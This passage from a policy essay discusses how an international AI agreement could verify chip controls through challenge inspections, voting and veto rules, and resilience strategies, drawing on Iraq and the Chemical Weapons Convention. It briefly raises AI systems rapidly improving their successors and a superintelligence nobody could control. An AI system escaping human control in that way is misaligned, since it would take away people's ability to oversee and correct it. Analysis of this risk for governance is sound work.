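Experts disagree about how long AI systems improving their own successors would take to reach superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months or years. MIRI considers it plausible that the process would be too fast for rivals to notice and respond. If MIRI is right, a government that waits until this process begins may be too late to inspect or use force, which is a reason to control chips earlier.

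Some emergencies might still leave no time for an inspection. An agreement could allow a state to disable the suspected chips immediately if it gave inspectors its evidence the same day. If the inspectors did not confirm the violation within a fixed time, the state would have to stop and pay for the damage. This would prevent a wrongful attack from turning into an open-ended war, though it would not undo the attack. Both drafts forbid using a protective action as a pretext for regime change, which was an American aim in Iraq.

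### Deception, vetoes and powerful states

Inspectors can be fooled, as UNSCOM was about Iraq's biological weapons. A state could show inspectors a harmless data centre while it trained a model elsewhere, so finding nothing at one site cannot clear the whole country. But the intelligence agencies were also wrong about Iraq, and in 2003 the inspectors were closer to the truth. The best protection is to combine inspections with intelligence. The accuser would give inspectors its strongest leads and say beforehand what finding would change its mind. If it could not name one, other governments would know that no inspection could satisfy it.

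A veto can also protect a country that is cheating. Under the consensus rule in the MIRI draft, either China or the United States could block a search of its own territory. Scher and colleagues accept this because no agreement would work without both countries, and neither is likely to let others outvote it on its security. The majority vote in the book treaty is better for finding facts but might keep those countries from joining.

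Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. As a compromise, an AI agreement could use that rule for inspections but make force much harder to authorize. A veto over force would still protect some guilty states, but inspectors could establish their guilt, and other countries could then stop selling them chips.

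No voting rule can physically stop a great power. Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. The United States would probably have invaded Iraq under any of the eight rules, since it was ready to act without the UN. The rules would mainly have influenced governments whose help it wanted, such as Britain's. An accuser in an AI dispute might need help from chipmakers, cloud companies or countries near the target, and they could refuse if inspectors had not confirmed the accusation. These companies and countries would have much less influence over an accuser that could act alone.

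Some researchers would therefore rather reduce the reasons for attacking. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, who is also a historian of the decision to invade Iraq, proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

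In Debs and Monteiro's model of preventive war, a country that could withstand a rival's advance would have less to lose by waiting for proof. Such resilience would help most against a rival's new power and much less against a superintelligence that nobody could control, which is the outcome MIRI fears most.
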